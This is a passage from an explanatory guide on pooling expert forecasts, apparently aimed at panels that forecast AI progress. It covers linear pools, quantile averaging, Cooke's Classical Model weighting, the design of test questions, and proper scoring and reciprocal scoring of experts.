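Quantile averaging can't correct intervals that are too narrow, because the averaged interval is only as wide as the experts' intervals are on average. If every expert's interval is 40% of the right width, the averaged interval will be too. Averaging may improve the centre, but the linear pool gets the same centre and also becomes wider when the experts disagree.

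The table shows how often 90% intervals would contain the outcome over many questions. In every row, the experts claim a standard deviation of 2.

| The experts' real errors | One expert alone | Quantile averaging | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts, standard deviation 2, independent | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| Two experts, standard deviation 5, independent | 49% | 65% | 83% |
| Two experts, standard deviation 5, identical | 49% | 49% | 49% |
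| Very large panel, standard deviation 5, half the variance shared | 49% | 65% | 94% |

In the third row, the experts all make the same mistake every time, so they never disagree and no pooling rule can reveal how overconfident they are. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, also warns about overconfident experts who think alike. The fourth row is probably the closest to a large AI panel, whose members read the same papers but draw different conclusions. Adding more experts to such a panel wouldn't help quantile averaging, because averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares.

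Roger Cooke's method, which uses test questions to weight experts, averages their distributions rather than their quantiles, even when the weights are equal, according to *3.5.1 Averaging quantiles*, a page from a TU Delft course on the method. Cooke and Colson (2015), in *Progress with Out of Sample Validation*, compared the two rules on 33 studies in which experts had answered test questions from their own fields. They multiplied calibration by informativeness to get a score. Averaging distributions with equal weights scored about 11 times higher than averaging quantiles, even though the score penalized its wider intervals. This doesn't mean it was 11 times more accurate, because scores run from about 2 to below 0.0001, and a few badly overconfident panels can produce enormous ratios.

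These results are the opposite of those of Lichtendahl and colleagues, perhaps because the experts differed. Professional economic forecasters answer similar questions every quarter and find out how accurate they were. The experts in Cooke's studies were mostly specialists who don't give percentiles for a living, so they are much more like a new panel of AI researchers. This explanation is plausible but not proven, because the two comparisons also used different scores.

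Cooke and Colson point out that quantile averaging can let a vague expert outweigh a precise one. At each quantile, the density of the averaged distribution is the harmonic mean of the experts' densities, which stays close to the smaller one. Suppose two experts both expect a benchmark score of 50, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with 19. The first expert gives a 95% chance to a score within 2 points of 50. The linear pool gives it 52%, while quantile averaging, with a standard deviation of 10, gives it only 16%.

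### The median of each quantile

The organiser can also take the median of the experts' values at each probability instead of the mean:

> *Q*(*p*) = median of *Q*₁(*p*), *Q*₂(*p*), …, *Q*ₙ(*p*)

With two experts, this is the same as quantile averaging. Suppose a third expert, C, gives a forecast with a mean of 12 and the same standard deviation of 2.

| Rule | 5th | 50th | 95th |
|---|---|---|---|
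| Linear pool | 7.8 | 12.5 | 22.1 |
| Quantile averaging | 10.7 | 14.0 | 17.3 |
| Median of each quantile | 8.7 | 12.0 | 15.3 |

C's quantile is the middle one at every probability, so the median is C's forecast. If B had a mean of 50 instead of 20, the median wouldn't change, while the centre of the quantile average would rise from 14 to 24. Using the median is therefore helpful if B typed the wrong number, but it loses information if B knows something the others don't.

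Protection against extreme answers is almost essential for quantities without an upper limit. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, a few enormous answers pushed the mean number of years into the hundreds of thousands, and Adamczewski found that he could combine the years only by taking the median.

*Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that, under certain conditions, taking the median of the experts' probabilities gives the same result as taking the median of their values. The two can differ when the number of experts is even, because the median is then the midpoint between the two middle answers. With only A and B, the median of the probabilities is the linear pool and the median of the values is the quantile average. The paper also finds that the median of the probabilities is sharper than their mean, and better calibrated if the experts are independent and well calibrated.

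A sharper pool is not obviously better when opinion is polarised. Adamczewski found that, for 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of respondents thought it almost impossible that machines would be able to do every occupation by then, and another thought it almost certain. The median falls in whichever cluster is bigger, so it can swing from a low probability to a high one if a few people move from one cluster to the other. Adamczewski used the median in his analysis, but rated his confidence that it was an improvement over the mean as very low.

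### The logarithmic pool

For a single probability, such as the chance of a catastrophe, the usual alternative to the linear pool is the logarithmic pool, which averages the experts' log-odds or, equivalently, takes the geometric mean of their odds. Neyman (2024) explains in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* that the logarithmic pool gives experts who report low probabilities more influence than the linear pool does.

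In Adamczewski's example, two experts say 1% and 10%, so their mean is 5.5%. If the first expert says 0.1% instead, the mean only falls to 5.05%, while the logarithmic pool falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. This is an advantage if the first expert has good reasons for saying 0.1% and not 1%, but if an expert carelessly says 0%, the whole pool becomes 0%.

That problem ruled it out for the AI Impacts survey, where many of the fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0 or 1 in almost every year. Replacing extreme answers with milder ones avoids the zeros but makes the result depend heavily on the cut-off. For whole distributions, the logarithmic pool multiplies the experts' densities and rescales the result. For A and B this gives the same narrow bell curve around 15 as quantile averaging, so it is just as vulnerable to overconfident experts.

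### Trimming, and experts who think alike

Trimming means leaving out some forecasts before pooling the rest. It can narrow or widen the pooled forecast, depending on which ones the organiser removes. Suppose five experts have means of 10, 12, 15, 18 and 20, all with a standard deviation of 2. Their linear pool has a standard deviation of 4.2. Removing the experts with the highest and lowest means reduces it to 3.2, while removing only the middle expert raises it to 4.6.

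Removing the outer forecasts therefore makes sense when the pool is too wide, and removing the middle ones when it is too narrow. Without a track record, the organiser doesn't know which problem the pool has. Most people who trim remove outliers because they look like mistakes, but this makes the pool worse when the experts are overconfident. It is better to ask an expert with a strange answer whether she meant it, and to correct or drop it only if she didn't.

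Trimming departs from equal weights by giving some experts a weight of zero. Krüger shows that equal weights are the best fixed weights for a linear pool if all the experts are equally accurate on average and every pair disagrees by the same amount on average. He considers equal accuracy a plausible default when forecasters have a short history or come and go, which describes a new panel well.

The second condition fails if some experts are near-copies of each other. Suppose two of three equally accurate experts work in the same team and always give the same forecast. The best weights are then 25% for each teammate and 50% for the third expert, so that the team counts once. If nine of the twelve experts on a panel come from one lab, the organiser should at least check how the combined forecast changes when the lab counts as one or two experts.

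### Choosing a rule

For a small panel of untested experts, the linear pool is the safest default. It keeps every view in the forecast and widens when the experts disagree. Its main fault is that it can be too wide, but this usually does less harm than leaving out an outcome that one of the experts predicted. It especially suits risk estimates, where most of the damage comes from outcomes that only a few experts expect.

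Quantile averaging is preferable if the experts' intervals have proved about wide enough and their disagreement seems to reflect noise more than rival theories. The case for it is also stronger for quartiles than for 5th and 95th percentiles, because people's 50% intervals were too wide in Budescu and Du's experiment, and a linear pool would widen such intervals further.

The median suits a large online survey, where nobody can check every answer and a few will be nonsense. An organiser who uses it should report the minority's view separately, because the median may not show it. The logarithmic pool is best kept for single probabilities from people who can be trusted to distinguish 1% from 0.1%.

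### How to read LEAP's ranges

Murphy and colleagues use a linear pool to show the full range of their panel's opinions. They fit a curve to each expert's quartiles, mix the curves, and split the variance of the mixture into uncertainty within experts and disagreement between them. Across all the questions for which experts gave quantiles, uncertainty within experts made up 49% of the variance and disagreement made up 51%. An organiser who published only the typical expert's uncertainty would therefore leave out about half of the variance.

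For the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the panel produced three different ranges:

| Range | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| 25th to 75th percentile of the linear pool | 7.3% | 34.6% |
| Median 25th percentile to median 75th percentile | 9% | 28% |
| Middle half of the experts' medians | 9% | 30% |

The linear pool's range is the widest because it is the only one that includes both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement between experts. Its standard deviation is 22 points, with 53% of the variance within experts and 47% between them, or about 16 points of uncertainty for a typical expert and about 15 points of disagreement between the experts' means. For 2025, the pool's standard deviation was 5.7 points, and 65% of the variance was within experts. Uncertainty and disagreement both grow with the horizon, but disagreement grows faster.

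The range from 9% to 28% is easy to mistake for the interval of some "median expert", but no such person need exist. The 9% is the middle answer when all the experts' 25th percentiles are in order, and the 28% is the middle answer when their 75th percentiles are in order. The two numbers can come from different people. Three invented experts produce exactly the same figures:

| Expert | 25th | 50th | 75th | Width of 50% interval |
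|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 4% | 8% | 12% | 8 points |
| E | 9% | 18% | 40% | 31 points |
| F | 20% | 24% | 28% | 8 points |
| Median of each column | 9% | 18% | 28% | 8 points |

The 9% comes from E and the 28% from F, and nobody gave an interval from 9% to 28%. That range is 19 points wide, while the median width of the experts' intervals is 8 points, so the medians don't show how wide a typical interval is. Murphy and colleagues warn that the range is not a typical confidence interval, though it gives some idea of how unsure the experts are. They plan to report the widths of individual experts' intervals in future work.

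"The median expert's 75th percentile is 28%" means that half the experts see at most a 25% chance that the share will exceed 28%, and the other half see at least a 25% chance. Taking the median is a legitimate way to pool the forecasts, but it mostly leaves out the experts' disagreement. The linear pool, which reflects that disagreement, has a 75th percentile of 34.6%.

The linear pool's figures have weaknesses too. LEAP asked only for quartiles on this question, so everything below the 25th percentile and above the 75th comes from the fitted curves. Variance depends heavily on those tails, so the 53/47 split is less reliable than it looks. Murphy and colleagues also say that their pool isn't necessarily the most accurate way to combine the forecasts, citing Ranjan and Gneiting's result as a reason. The pool is well suited to their purpose, which is to describe what the panel believes.

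### What to publish

The organiser should publish every expert's percentiles, without names. Readers can then calculate any pool they like, and can see whether a wide range comes from experts who are each unsure or from two confident groups who disagree. If the panel is so small that people would be easy to identify, the organiser should publish a summary of the spread instead. Adamczewski's suggested wording for the AI Impacts survey is a good example. It gives the median expert's 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and the range for the middle half of the experts, 1% to 60%.

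The description of the pooling rule should be detailed enough for someone else to reproduce the result. "We averaged the forecasts" could refer to an interval of 7.4 to 22.6 or one of 11.7 to 18.3. For a linear pool, the description should include the kind of curve fitted to each expert's quantiles, any weights, and how missing or impossible answers were handled.

The simplest sensitivity check recalculates the pool with each of the other rules, then leaves out one expert at a time, to show how much the headline result depends on these choices. For A, B and C, the 95th percentile is 22.1 with the linear pool, 17.3 with quantile averaging and 15.3 with the median. Leaving out A or C moves the linear pool's figure by only half a point, but leaving out B lowers it to 14.7, so readers should be told that the top of the range depends on one expert.

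Panels that repeat their questions also need to check for changes in membership. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026), a study of inflation surveys, shows that the pooled uncertainty can change simply because a forecaster with unusual views joins or drops out. If B skipped the second survey, the standard deviation of the linear pool would fall from 4.8 to 2.2, and the panel would seem much more certain even though A and C hadn't changed their minds. LEAP lost experts between its first two surveys, so the risk is real. Before reporting a trend, the organiser should recalculate it using only the experts who answered both times.

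## Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Equal weights are reasonable when an organiser knows nothing about how well each expert forecasts. But the organiser can learn something about this in a day by giving the experts test questions. Roger Cooke's Classical Model is the main method for turning their answers into weights.

### From ten answers to a weight

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain the method in detail. Its main steps are:

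1. The organiser writes about ten test questions from the experts' field.
2. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every test question and every question of interest.
3. Once the true values are available, the organiser counts how many fell into each of the four ranges that an expert's percentiles create.
4. Comparing these counts with the expected ones gives the expert's calibration score.
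5. The narrowness of her forecasts gives her information score.
6. The organiser multiplies the two scores, replaces the product with zero for experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off, and divides each product by the total to get the weights.
7. The weights go into a linear pool, which the organiser scores on the test questions as if it were another expert.

A calibrated expert should find 5% of the outcomes below her 5th percentile, 45% between her 5th and 50th, 45% between her 50th and 95th, and 5% above her 95th. If *N* is the number of test questions, *s* the observed share in a range and *p* the expected share, the distance between the two sets of shares is:

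> statistic = 2 × *N* × sum over the four ranges of *s* × ln(*s* ÷ *p*)

An empty range adds nothing to the sum. The table shows this calculation for two invented experts, X and Y, who each answered ten questions.

| Range | Expected | X observed | X: *s* × ln(*s* ÷ *p*) | Y observed | Y: *s* × ln(*s* ÷ *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5th | 5% | 30% | 0.538 | 10% | 0.069 |
| 5th to 50th | 45% | 30% | −0.122 | 40% | −0.047 |
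| 50th to 95th | 45% | 20% | −0.162 | 50% | 0.053 |
| Above 95th | 5% | 20% | 0.277 | 0% | 0 |
| Sum | | | 0.531 | | 0.075 |
| Statistic (sum × 20) | | | 10.6 | | 1.5 |
| Calibration score | | | 0.014 | | 0.68 |

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large, according to a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. X's score of 0.014 means that a perfectly calibrated expert would get counts at least as lopsided as hers about 1.4% of the time, not that she has a 1.4% chance of being calibrated.

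Bias lowers the score, as do intervals that are too narrow. For the invented expert in the table of ten benchmarks at the start, six outcomes fell inside her range and four fell above it. Her counts are 0, 1, 5 and 4, which give a score of 0.002. If two outcomes had fallen below her range and two above it, with the other six split evenly around her medians, she would have scored 0.10.

The best possible score on ten questions is 0.83, for counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1. A perfect 1 requires at least 20 questions, because 5% of any smaller number of outcomes is less than one outcome. A third expert, Z, has the counts that score 0.83.

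The information score uses a similar sum to measure how far a forecast is from spreading its probability evenly over the whole scale:

> information = sum over the four ranges of probability × ln(probability ÷ share of the scale)

On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 5, 50 and 95 has an information score of zero. Typical forecasts of 40, 45 and 50 would give X a score of 1.76. Typical forecasts of 20, 45 and 80 would give Y a score of 0.24, and 30, 50 and 70 would give Z a score of 0.55.

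An expert can get a high information score despite giving a wide 90% interval. In an example from Hanea and Nane, 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of 15, 17 and 75 score about the same as 40, 50 and 60. The first interval is three times as wide, but that expert puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17. For quantities without natural limits, the scale usually runs from just below the panel's lowest answer to just above its highest, so one extreme answer can raise everyone else's information scores.

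| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight without a cut-off | Weight with X below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.014 | 1.76 | 0.025 | 4% | 0% |
| Y | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.163 | 25% | 26% |
| Z | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.456 | 71% | 74% |

X is seven times as informative as Y, but her calibration score is about one-fiftieth of Y's, so she gets little weight despite her narrow intervals. Within a panel, information scores usually differ by a factor of about three, and calibration scores by several orders of magnitude.

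Suppose X, Y and Z give chances of 2%, 18% and 50% that a benchmark score will exceed 70, the level at which a company would need new safeguards. Equal weights give a pooled chance of 23%, while the weights in the last column give 42%. Removing the cut-off changes the latter only slightly, to 40%.

The organiser tries each expert's calibration score in turn as the cut-off, builds the resulting pool, and keeps the cut-off whose pool has the highest product of calibration and information. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, explains that the method needs a cut-off so that an expert can maximise her expected score in the long run only by stating what she really believes.

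Most organisers use a variant called item weights, which replaces an expert's average information score with her information score on each question. An expert who gives an unusually wide interval for one question gets less weight on that question but keeps her usual weight on the others.

### A panel of nine

Real weights can be much more lopsided than these. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a study of the damage that ship-borne invasive species have done to the American Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 41 questions of interest and 13 test questions about fishing, wildlife watching and water costs in 2006. Government agencies had not yet published the 2006 figures, so nobody could look them up.

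| Expert or pool | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 6 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 65% |
| Expert 2 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 35% |
| Six others | all below 0.001 | 0.58 to 1.52 | 0% |
| Expert 9 | 0.000000002 | 2.34 | 0% |
| Equal-weight pool | 0.04 | 0.28 | |
| Performance-weighted pool | 0.93 | 0.42 | |

Expert 9 was the most informative and by far the worst calibrated. The performance-weighted pool left out seven of the nine experts, yet its median damage estimates were similar to those of the equal-weight pool. The main difference was that the equal-weight pool's 90% intervals were 34% wider on average.

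### How individual experts have scored

The TU Delft database collects studies that used the method. The first 45, done up to 2006, varied a lot in design, with panels of 4 to 77 experts. Later studies are more uniform, so most recent analyses start with the 33 panels that met between 2006 and March 2015. These panels covered subjects such as melting ice sheets, volcanoes, airport safety and the treatment of haemophilia.

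Colson and Cooke report that 87 of the 320 experts on those panels had a calibration score above 0.05. More than half of the 320 scored below 0.005, and about a third scored below 0.0001. Panels most often used ten questions, and with that many, a perfectly calibrated expert would score below 0.05 only about 3% of the time. So bad luck can't explain why 73% of the experts failed to score above 0.05, though some may have failed because several outcomes on their panel were correlated.

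*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports a similar result for a larger set of 49 panels, with 530 experts and 580 test questions. About three quarters of the experts scored below 0.05. All had passed some kind of selection for expertise, so an AI organiser shouldn't expect credentials to guarantee good intervals.

Performance weights can only help if the panel includes an expert worth weighting, and most of the 33 panels did. About two thirds had at least two experts with scores above 0.05, while about a fifth had none.

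### Performance weights against equal weights

On the test questions, the performance-weighted pool had a higher product of calibration and information than the equal-weight pool in 31 of the 33 panels. But the organisers had used the same questions to set the weights, so this comparison is biased in favour of weighting.

A fairer comparison sets the weights on some of the test questions and scores both pools on the rest. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, used 80% of each panel's questions to set the weights and repeated the comparison for every possible split. A panel with ten questions has 45 such splits. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 panels. If the two methods were equally good, this would happen about once in a thousand times.

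Cooke and colleagues extended this analysis to the 49 panels, and performance weights did better in 42. If the results for the original 33 panels didn't change, performance weights did better in all 16 new panels.

The advantage of performance weights came from narrower forecasts. On held-out questions from the 49 panels, the mean calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. In the earlier 33 panels, performance weights roughly doubled the information score, which corresponds to 90% intervals about half as wide. The product of the two scores therefore favours performance weights, but an organiser who mostly worries about missing an extreme outcome may prefer the wider, equally weighted forecast.

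The held-out calibration scores are also a weak test for overconfidence. With only two questions held out, a pool whose 90% interval misses one of them still scores 0.19. The evidence that performance weights narrow forecasts is much stronger than the evidence that the narrower forecasts aren't overconfident.

Weighting matters less for anyone who only needs a central estimate. Cooke and colleagues compared three estimates with 570 true values. Averaging the experts' medians gave typical errors 1.46 times as large as those of the equal-weight pool's median, and 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted pool's. The equal-weight pool's errors were only about 13% larger than the performance-weighted pool's, even though the weights had been set using the same questions. Most of the improvement over averaging medians therefore came from pooling whole distributions.

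One of those questions was how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The answer was 200. The 48 experts' medians averaged 533, but the medians of both pools were close to 200.

### Disputes over the tests

Other researchers got weaker results. Clemen removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and scored the pool on the removed question. Performance weights did better in 9 of the 14 studies he chose, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach on 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, but they found none in a later analysis of 40.

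Cooke (2013) argues in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* that testing performance weights by removing one question at a time and predicting its answer is biased against them. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, they deserve equal weights, and the pool gives heads a 50% chance. If one of the tails is removed, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by 4 to 1, so the pool gives heads a 68% chance and the missing tail only 32%. Removing a head has the reverse effect. Each removal shifts weight towards the expert who was wrong about the missing toss, so the pool always gives that toss less than a 50% chance.

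This is a good objection to the test, but it also shows how unstable the weights are. In a nuclear safety study with 23 test questions, removing one question could raise an expert's weight from 77% to 100% or lower it to 41%.

The share of test questions used to set the weights also matters. In the analysis of 33 panels, performance weights beat equal weights in only 19 when that share was 20% (two questions out of ten), but in 26 when it was 70% or 80%. Colson and Cooke prefer 80% because the weights are then more stable and closer to those the panel used. Equal weights did not do better overall at any split, but the results suggest that two or three test questions are too few to be of much use.

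Most of this evidence comes from Cooke and his collaborators, who also chose the score. The score multiplies calibration by information, which is a reasonable way to reward both, but a different score could favour another pool. Bolger and Rowe, two critics of the method, argued in 2015 that only experiments could show whether unequal weights are useful.

### Ten questions are very few

Luck strongly affects a ten-question score. Cooke simulated an expert whose 90% intervals contain only 60% of outcomes and compared her with a perfectly calibrated one. The overconfident expert got the higher calibration score 24% of the time on five questions and 14% of the time on ten. With ten questions, requiring a minimum score of 0.05 would let through 46% of such overconfident experts.

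Small differences in an expert's answers can also change the score a lot. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical 5th and 95th percentiles on ten questions and differed only in four medians, which one of them got exactly right. An outcome equal to the median counts as below it, so the numbers of outcomes in the four ranges between her percentiles were 1, 6, 2 and 1, and she scored 0.39 while the other expert scored 0.83. Hanea and Nane conclude that scores above 0.05 or so shouldn't be used to make fine distinctions. Yet the weights are proportional to those scores, so if the two experts had equal information scores, the one with four perfect medians would get less than half the other's weight.

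The obvious remedy is to ask more questions. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten, but Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a workshop that lasts a day or more and has up to 35 questions of interest. They base this on experience, not on a study of how quickly experts tire. Extra questions make the test stricter, so scores from panels with different numbers of questions aren't directly comparable. If X had the same shares on 20 questions, her score would fall from 0.014 to about 0.0001.

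Even 16 test questions may be too few for stable weights. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts, Cooke and colleagues calculated the experts' weights from 13 of the 16 questions, once for each of the 560 ways to choose those 13. Eight experts received some weight in at least one calculation, and seven of them received no weight in some calculations and all of it in others. The researchers accept that their results support the method but can't validate any particular set of weights.

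### When one expert gets all the weight

Item weights gave all the weight to a single expert in 13 of the 33 panels, and weights based on average information did so in 15. An organiser who recruits twelve people for their range of views may find it hard to explain why the published forecast uses only one person's answers.

Defenders reply that an expert who receives all the weight often deserves it. Across the 49 panels, when one expert had all the weight, the performance-weighted pool typically had a held-out score 2.0 times that of the equal-weight pool, compared with 1.4 times when several experts shared the weight. The quality of the best expert predicted the benefit of weighting much better than the number of experts or test questions did.

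Hanea and Nane add that "weight zero does not mean value zero". An expert with zero weight may simply agree with others who already have some, and her answers still help set the scale for the information scores. In an earlier ice-sheet study, removing one such expert lowered the pool's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3. But affecting the calculation doesn't put an expert's opinion into the forecast. If the only expert who expects AI progress to stall has zero weight, the pool may leave that possibility out.

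The weighting can also produce a pool that scores worse than any of the experts in it. This happened in a defence study with a pool of three experts who had each achieved the best possible score on 13 questions. Removing one of them restored the score. Hanea and Nane suspect that correlated answers caused the drop, but they don't know exactly how.

In a study of surgery, no expert was well calibrated, and the best had a calibration score of only 0.03. Performance weights scored 0.61 against 0.36 for equal weights on the questions used to set the weights, but they scored lower than equal weights on held-out questions for every size of split. Colson and Cooke suggest that the organiser might choose equal weights in such a case. An organiser should always publish both pools and say which experts received weight. If the two pools lead to different decisions, readers need to know that the choice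 depends on ten or fifteen test questions.

### Whether the skill is real, and whether it carries over

The best expert may have scored highest only because she was less tired that day or happened to get questions that suited her. To test this, Cooke and colleagues took each test question and randomly assigned the panel's answers to imaginary experts, then scored these imaginary experts as if they were real. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 panels.

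If differences between experts were only noise, the real panel's average calibration score should beat 95% of the shuffled panels' averages in two or three of the 49 cases. It did so in 20. The researchers estimate that noise alone could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

So some experts really are better than others across a set of test questions. Part of the difference may come from a lasting habit, such as always giving intervals that are too narrow, which would probably affect the questions of interest too. But all the answers came from the same exercise, so the shuffling can't show whether an expert will be as good next year or on another subject.

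Hardly anyone has been able to check directly whether experts who do better on test questions also do better on the questions of interest. Colson and Cooke report that researchers later observed the quantities of interest in only 2 of the first 45 studies and in none of the next 33. The case for weighting therefore rests on how well experts' performance on some test questions predicts their performance on others.

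General-knowledge questions are a poor test because experts do no better than other people on questions such as the population of Venice, and their answers don't predict how well they will do in their own field. The organiser should also ask test questions in the same form as the questions of interest, because in a couple of studies, people who were good at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how two quantities depend on each other.

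Easier ways to set unequal weights have a poor record. In six panels that Burgman and colleagues studied, the experts' ratings of one another matched experience and publications but not performance. Weights based on scientific citations have also produced badly calibrated pools. An organiser who can't write good test questions should keep equal weights rather than ask the panel who its best members are.

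### Writing test questions for an AI panel

None of the 33 studies that Cooke lists for 2006 to March 2015 was about AI, so an organiser can't copy test questions from them. But AI has an advantage over ice sheets because companies and evaluators publish new measurements every few weeks.

Hanea and Nane rank test questions by how close they are to the subject and by whether the outcome already exists. The table applies their ranking to a panel forecasting the best score on a hard mathematics benchmark at the end of next year.

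| | Nobody knows the outcome yet | The outcome exists but isn't public |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics benchmarks | Best: the top score when a benchmark updates its results next month | Good: results that an evaluator has collected but not published |
| Related subjects | Good: the top score on a programming benchmark due in three weeks | Last resort: unpublished results from an older programming test |

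Ten versions of "What will the top score be?" would be a narrow test. With an evaluator's help, the organiser could also ask:

- What percentage of 200 new problems will a named model solve on its first attempt?
- How many points will its score rise if it gets ten times as much computing time?
- What percentage of the same problems will a group of graduate students solve in four hours each?
- By how many points will the evaluator's result differ from the one that the company announced?

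Answering these questions takes knowledge of models, tests and people, and extending a single trend line helps little. Hanea and Nane advise organisers to write such questions with one or two people from the field, who then can't join the panel.

Leaked answers are a bigger problem for AI than for most subjects. A lab employee may have seen the unpublished results, and a chatbot with web access can find a leaderboard in seconds. In such cases, the score measures access to information instead of skill at setting intervals. If the outcomes already exist, each expert should answer on a call with the organiser. If they don't exist yet, she can answer in her own time, but she should disclose any inside knowledge and skip the questions it affects.

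The most serious danger is that one event, such as the release of an unexpectedly strong model during the test month, decides all the answers. In the extreme case, all ten outcomes fall in the same range out of an expert's four, and her score is about 0.001 at best, even if she is perfectly calibrated. A colleague who expected the release will get nearly all the weight for being right about one thing. Questions about older models, human performance and the effects of computing time are useful partly because a new release doesn't change their answers.

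Benchmarks near their ceiling make poor tests too. If the best model already solves 97% of the problems, every expert will give an interval from about 97 to 100, and the experts' scores will mostly reflect how they handle the upper limit of 100. The same problem arises at the lower limit with a new benchmark on which nearly every model scores zero.

Time may also limit what the organiser can ask. At the median LEAP expert's pace, 15 test questions would take two hours, though leaving out the written reasons would shorten this. The method has worked best in interviews and workshops. Experts in the World Health Organization's large remote study of food-borne disease performed less well than those on the 33 panels, though the remote format may not have been the cause. Cooke and colleagues discourage mailing questionnaires to a large group in the hope that enough people reply. An organiser with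 a panel of hundreds could test a smaller group properly and compare its forecast with the full panel's.

Skill at short-range forecasts may not carry over to forecasts of AGI, however good the test questions are. Performance weights are easiest to defend for forecasts of a benchmark score a year away, because month-ahead test questions closely resemble them. For a forecast of AGI, the organiser should keep equal weights as the main result and show the performance-weighted pool beside it. If the main question asks for a year, some test questions should also ask for dates, such as the day a company will release its next model.

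## Scoring and paying experts before the outcome is known

Test questions can show which experts set good intervals, but an expert can do well on the test and then rush through the questions the organiser cares about. Paying for accuracy gives her a reason to take them seriously. The payment must depend on a score that she can't improve by reporting something she doesn't believe. If the outcome is far off, the organiser also has to score her against something else.

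### A score for one percentile

The quantile score, also known as the pinball loss, penalises the distance between a percentile and the outcome, but by different amounts above and below. For a percentile with stated probability *p*:

> outcome above the percentile: cost = *p* × (outcome − percentile)
>
> outcome below the percentile: cost = (1 − *p*) × (percentile − outcome)

Suppose an expert's 95th percentile is 20. An outcome of 30 gives her a penalty of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, and an outcome of 10 gives her a penalty of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. Both outcomes are ten away from her forecast, but the penalty for the higher one is 19 times as large because outcomes above a 95th percentile should be rare.

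These uneven penalties reward honest answers. Suppose she says 20 but believes there is a 10% chance of a higher outcome. Raising her answer by a point reduces her penalty by 0.95 if the outcome is higher and increases it by 0.05 if it isn't. The expected reduction is 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095 and the expected increase is 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045, so she should raise her answer. Raising it further keeps helping until she reaches her true 95th percentile, where the chance of a higher outcome is 5% and the expected reduction and increase are both 0.0475. The same argument works for any other percentile. Statisticians call a score proper if honest answers give the best expected result.

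### A score for the whole interval

Adding the quantile scores for the 5th and 95th percentiles and multiplying by 20 gives a score for the 90% interval:

> interval score = width + 20 × distance by which the outcome missed the interval

A lower score is better. A 90% interval from 20 to 80 scores 60, its width, if it contains the outcome. If the outcome is 83, which is 3 above the interval, the score is 60 + 20 × 3 = 120. The multiplier is 2 divided by the probability outside the interval, so it falls to 4 for a 50% interval.

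The invented expert whose intervals contained six of the ten benchmark outcomes has an average interval score of 122. Answering "0 to 100" every time, which conveys no information, would have given her a better (lower) average of 100. If she had doubled the distance from her median to each limit, without going below 0 or above 100, her average would have been 73.

Both scores are in the units of the question, so an error in a forecast of investment in billions of dollars could dominate the average. The organiser has to put the scores on a common scale before averaging them, for example by dividing each score by the panel's typical score on that question.

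### Paying experts to predict another panel

Scores that depend on the outcome are little use for an AGI forecast that may not resolve until 2050, and they can't reward an expert for correctly predicting human extinction. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) suggests paying forecasters for predicting what another skilled group will forecast. The organiser recruits people with strong records and divides them into two groups that can't communicate. The closer someone's forecast is to the other group's median, the more she earns.

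An expert can't see the other group's answers, but she knows its members are skilled and are trying to predict her group's answer in turn. Her best guide to their answer is the evidence about the question. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, describes the most accurate answer as a stable Schelling point, one that people converge on without talking because each expects the others to choose it.

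Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other could converge on several different answers. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three agree. If the others are going to say 0, nobody gains by doing the work. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, and expect anyone who does it to reach the same answer, they can win only by doing it too.

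### How well reciprocal scoring worked

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions about the end of that month, such as the oil price, the temperature in New York and Covid cases in India. After exclusions, 1,284 people from an online survey platform gave five percentiles for each question. The researchers randomly assigned people to groups, each with five $100 prizes but a different way of winning them. The table shows each group's typical error, in standard deviations from the lottery group's mean, with lower numbers being better.

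| How people could win $100 | People | Error of the medians | Error of all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| By lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| By matching a panel of superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| By matching the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |

On the medians, rewarding people for matching the superforecasters worked as well as rewarding them for matching the outcome (p = 0.40), and both clearly beat the lottery. The 17 superforecasters scored better still, at −0.87.

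Across all five percentiles, people who tried to match the outcome did slightly better than those who tried to match the superforecasters (p = 0.03). But the researchers added up the squared distances between each percentile and the outcome, which isn't a proper score for percentiles. Forecasters do best under that score by giving their mean for all five percentiles, so it penalises ranges that reflect their real uncertainty. The group matching superforecasters had a wider gap between its median 5th and 95th percentiles on eight of the ten questions, and the same gap on the other two. A quantile score might have reduced or reversed the difference in accuracy.

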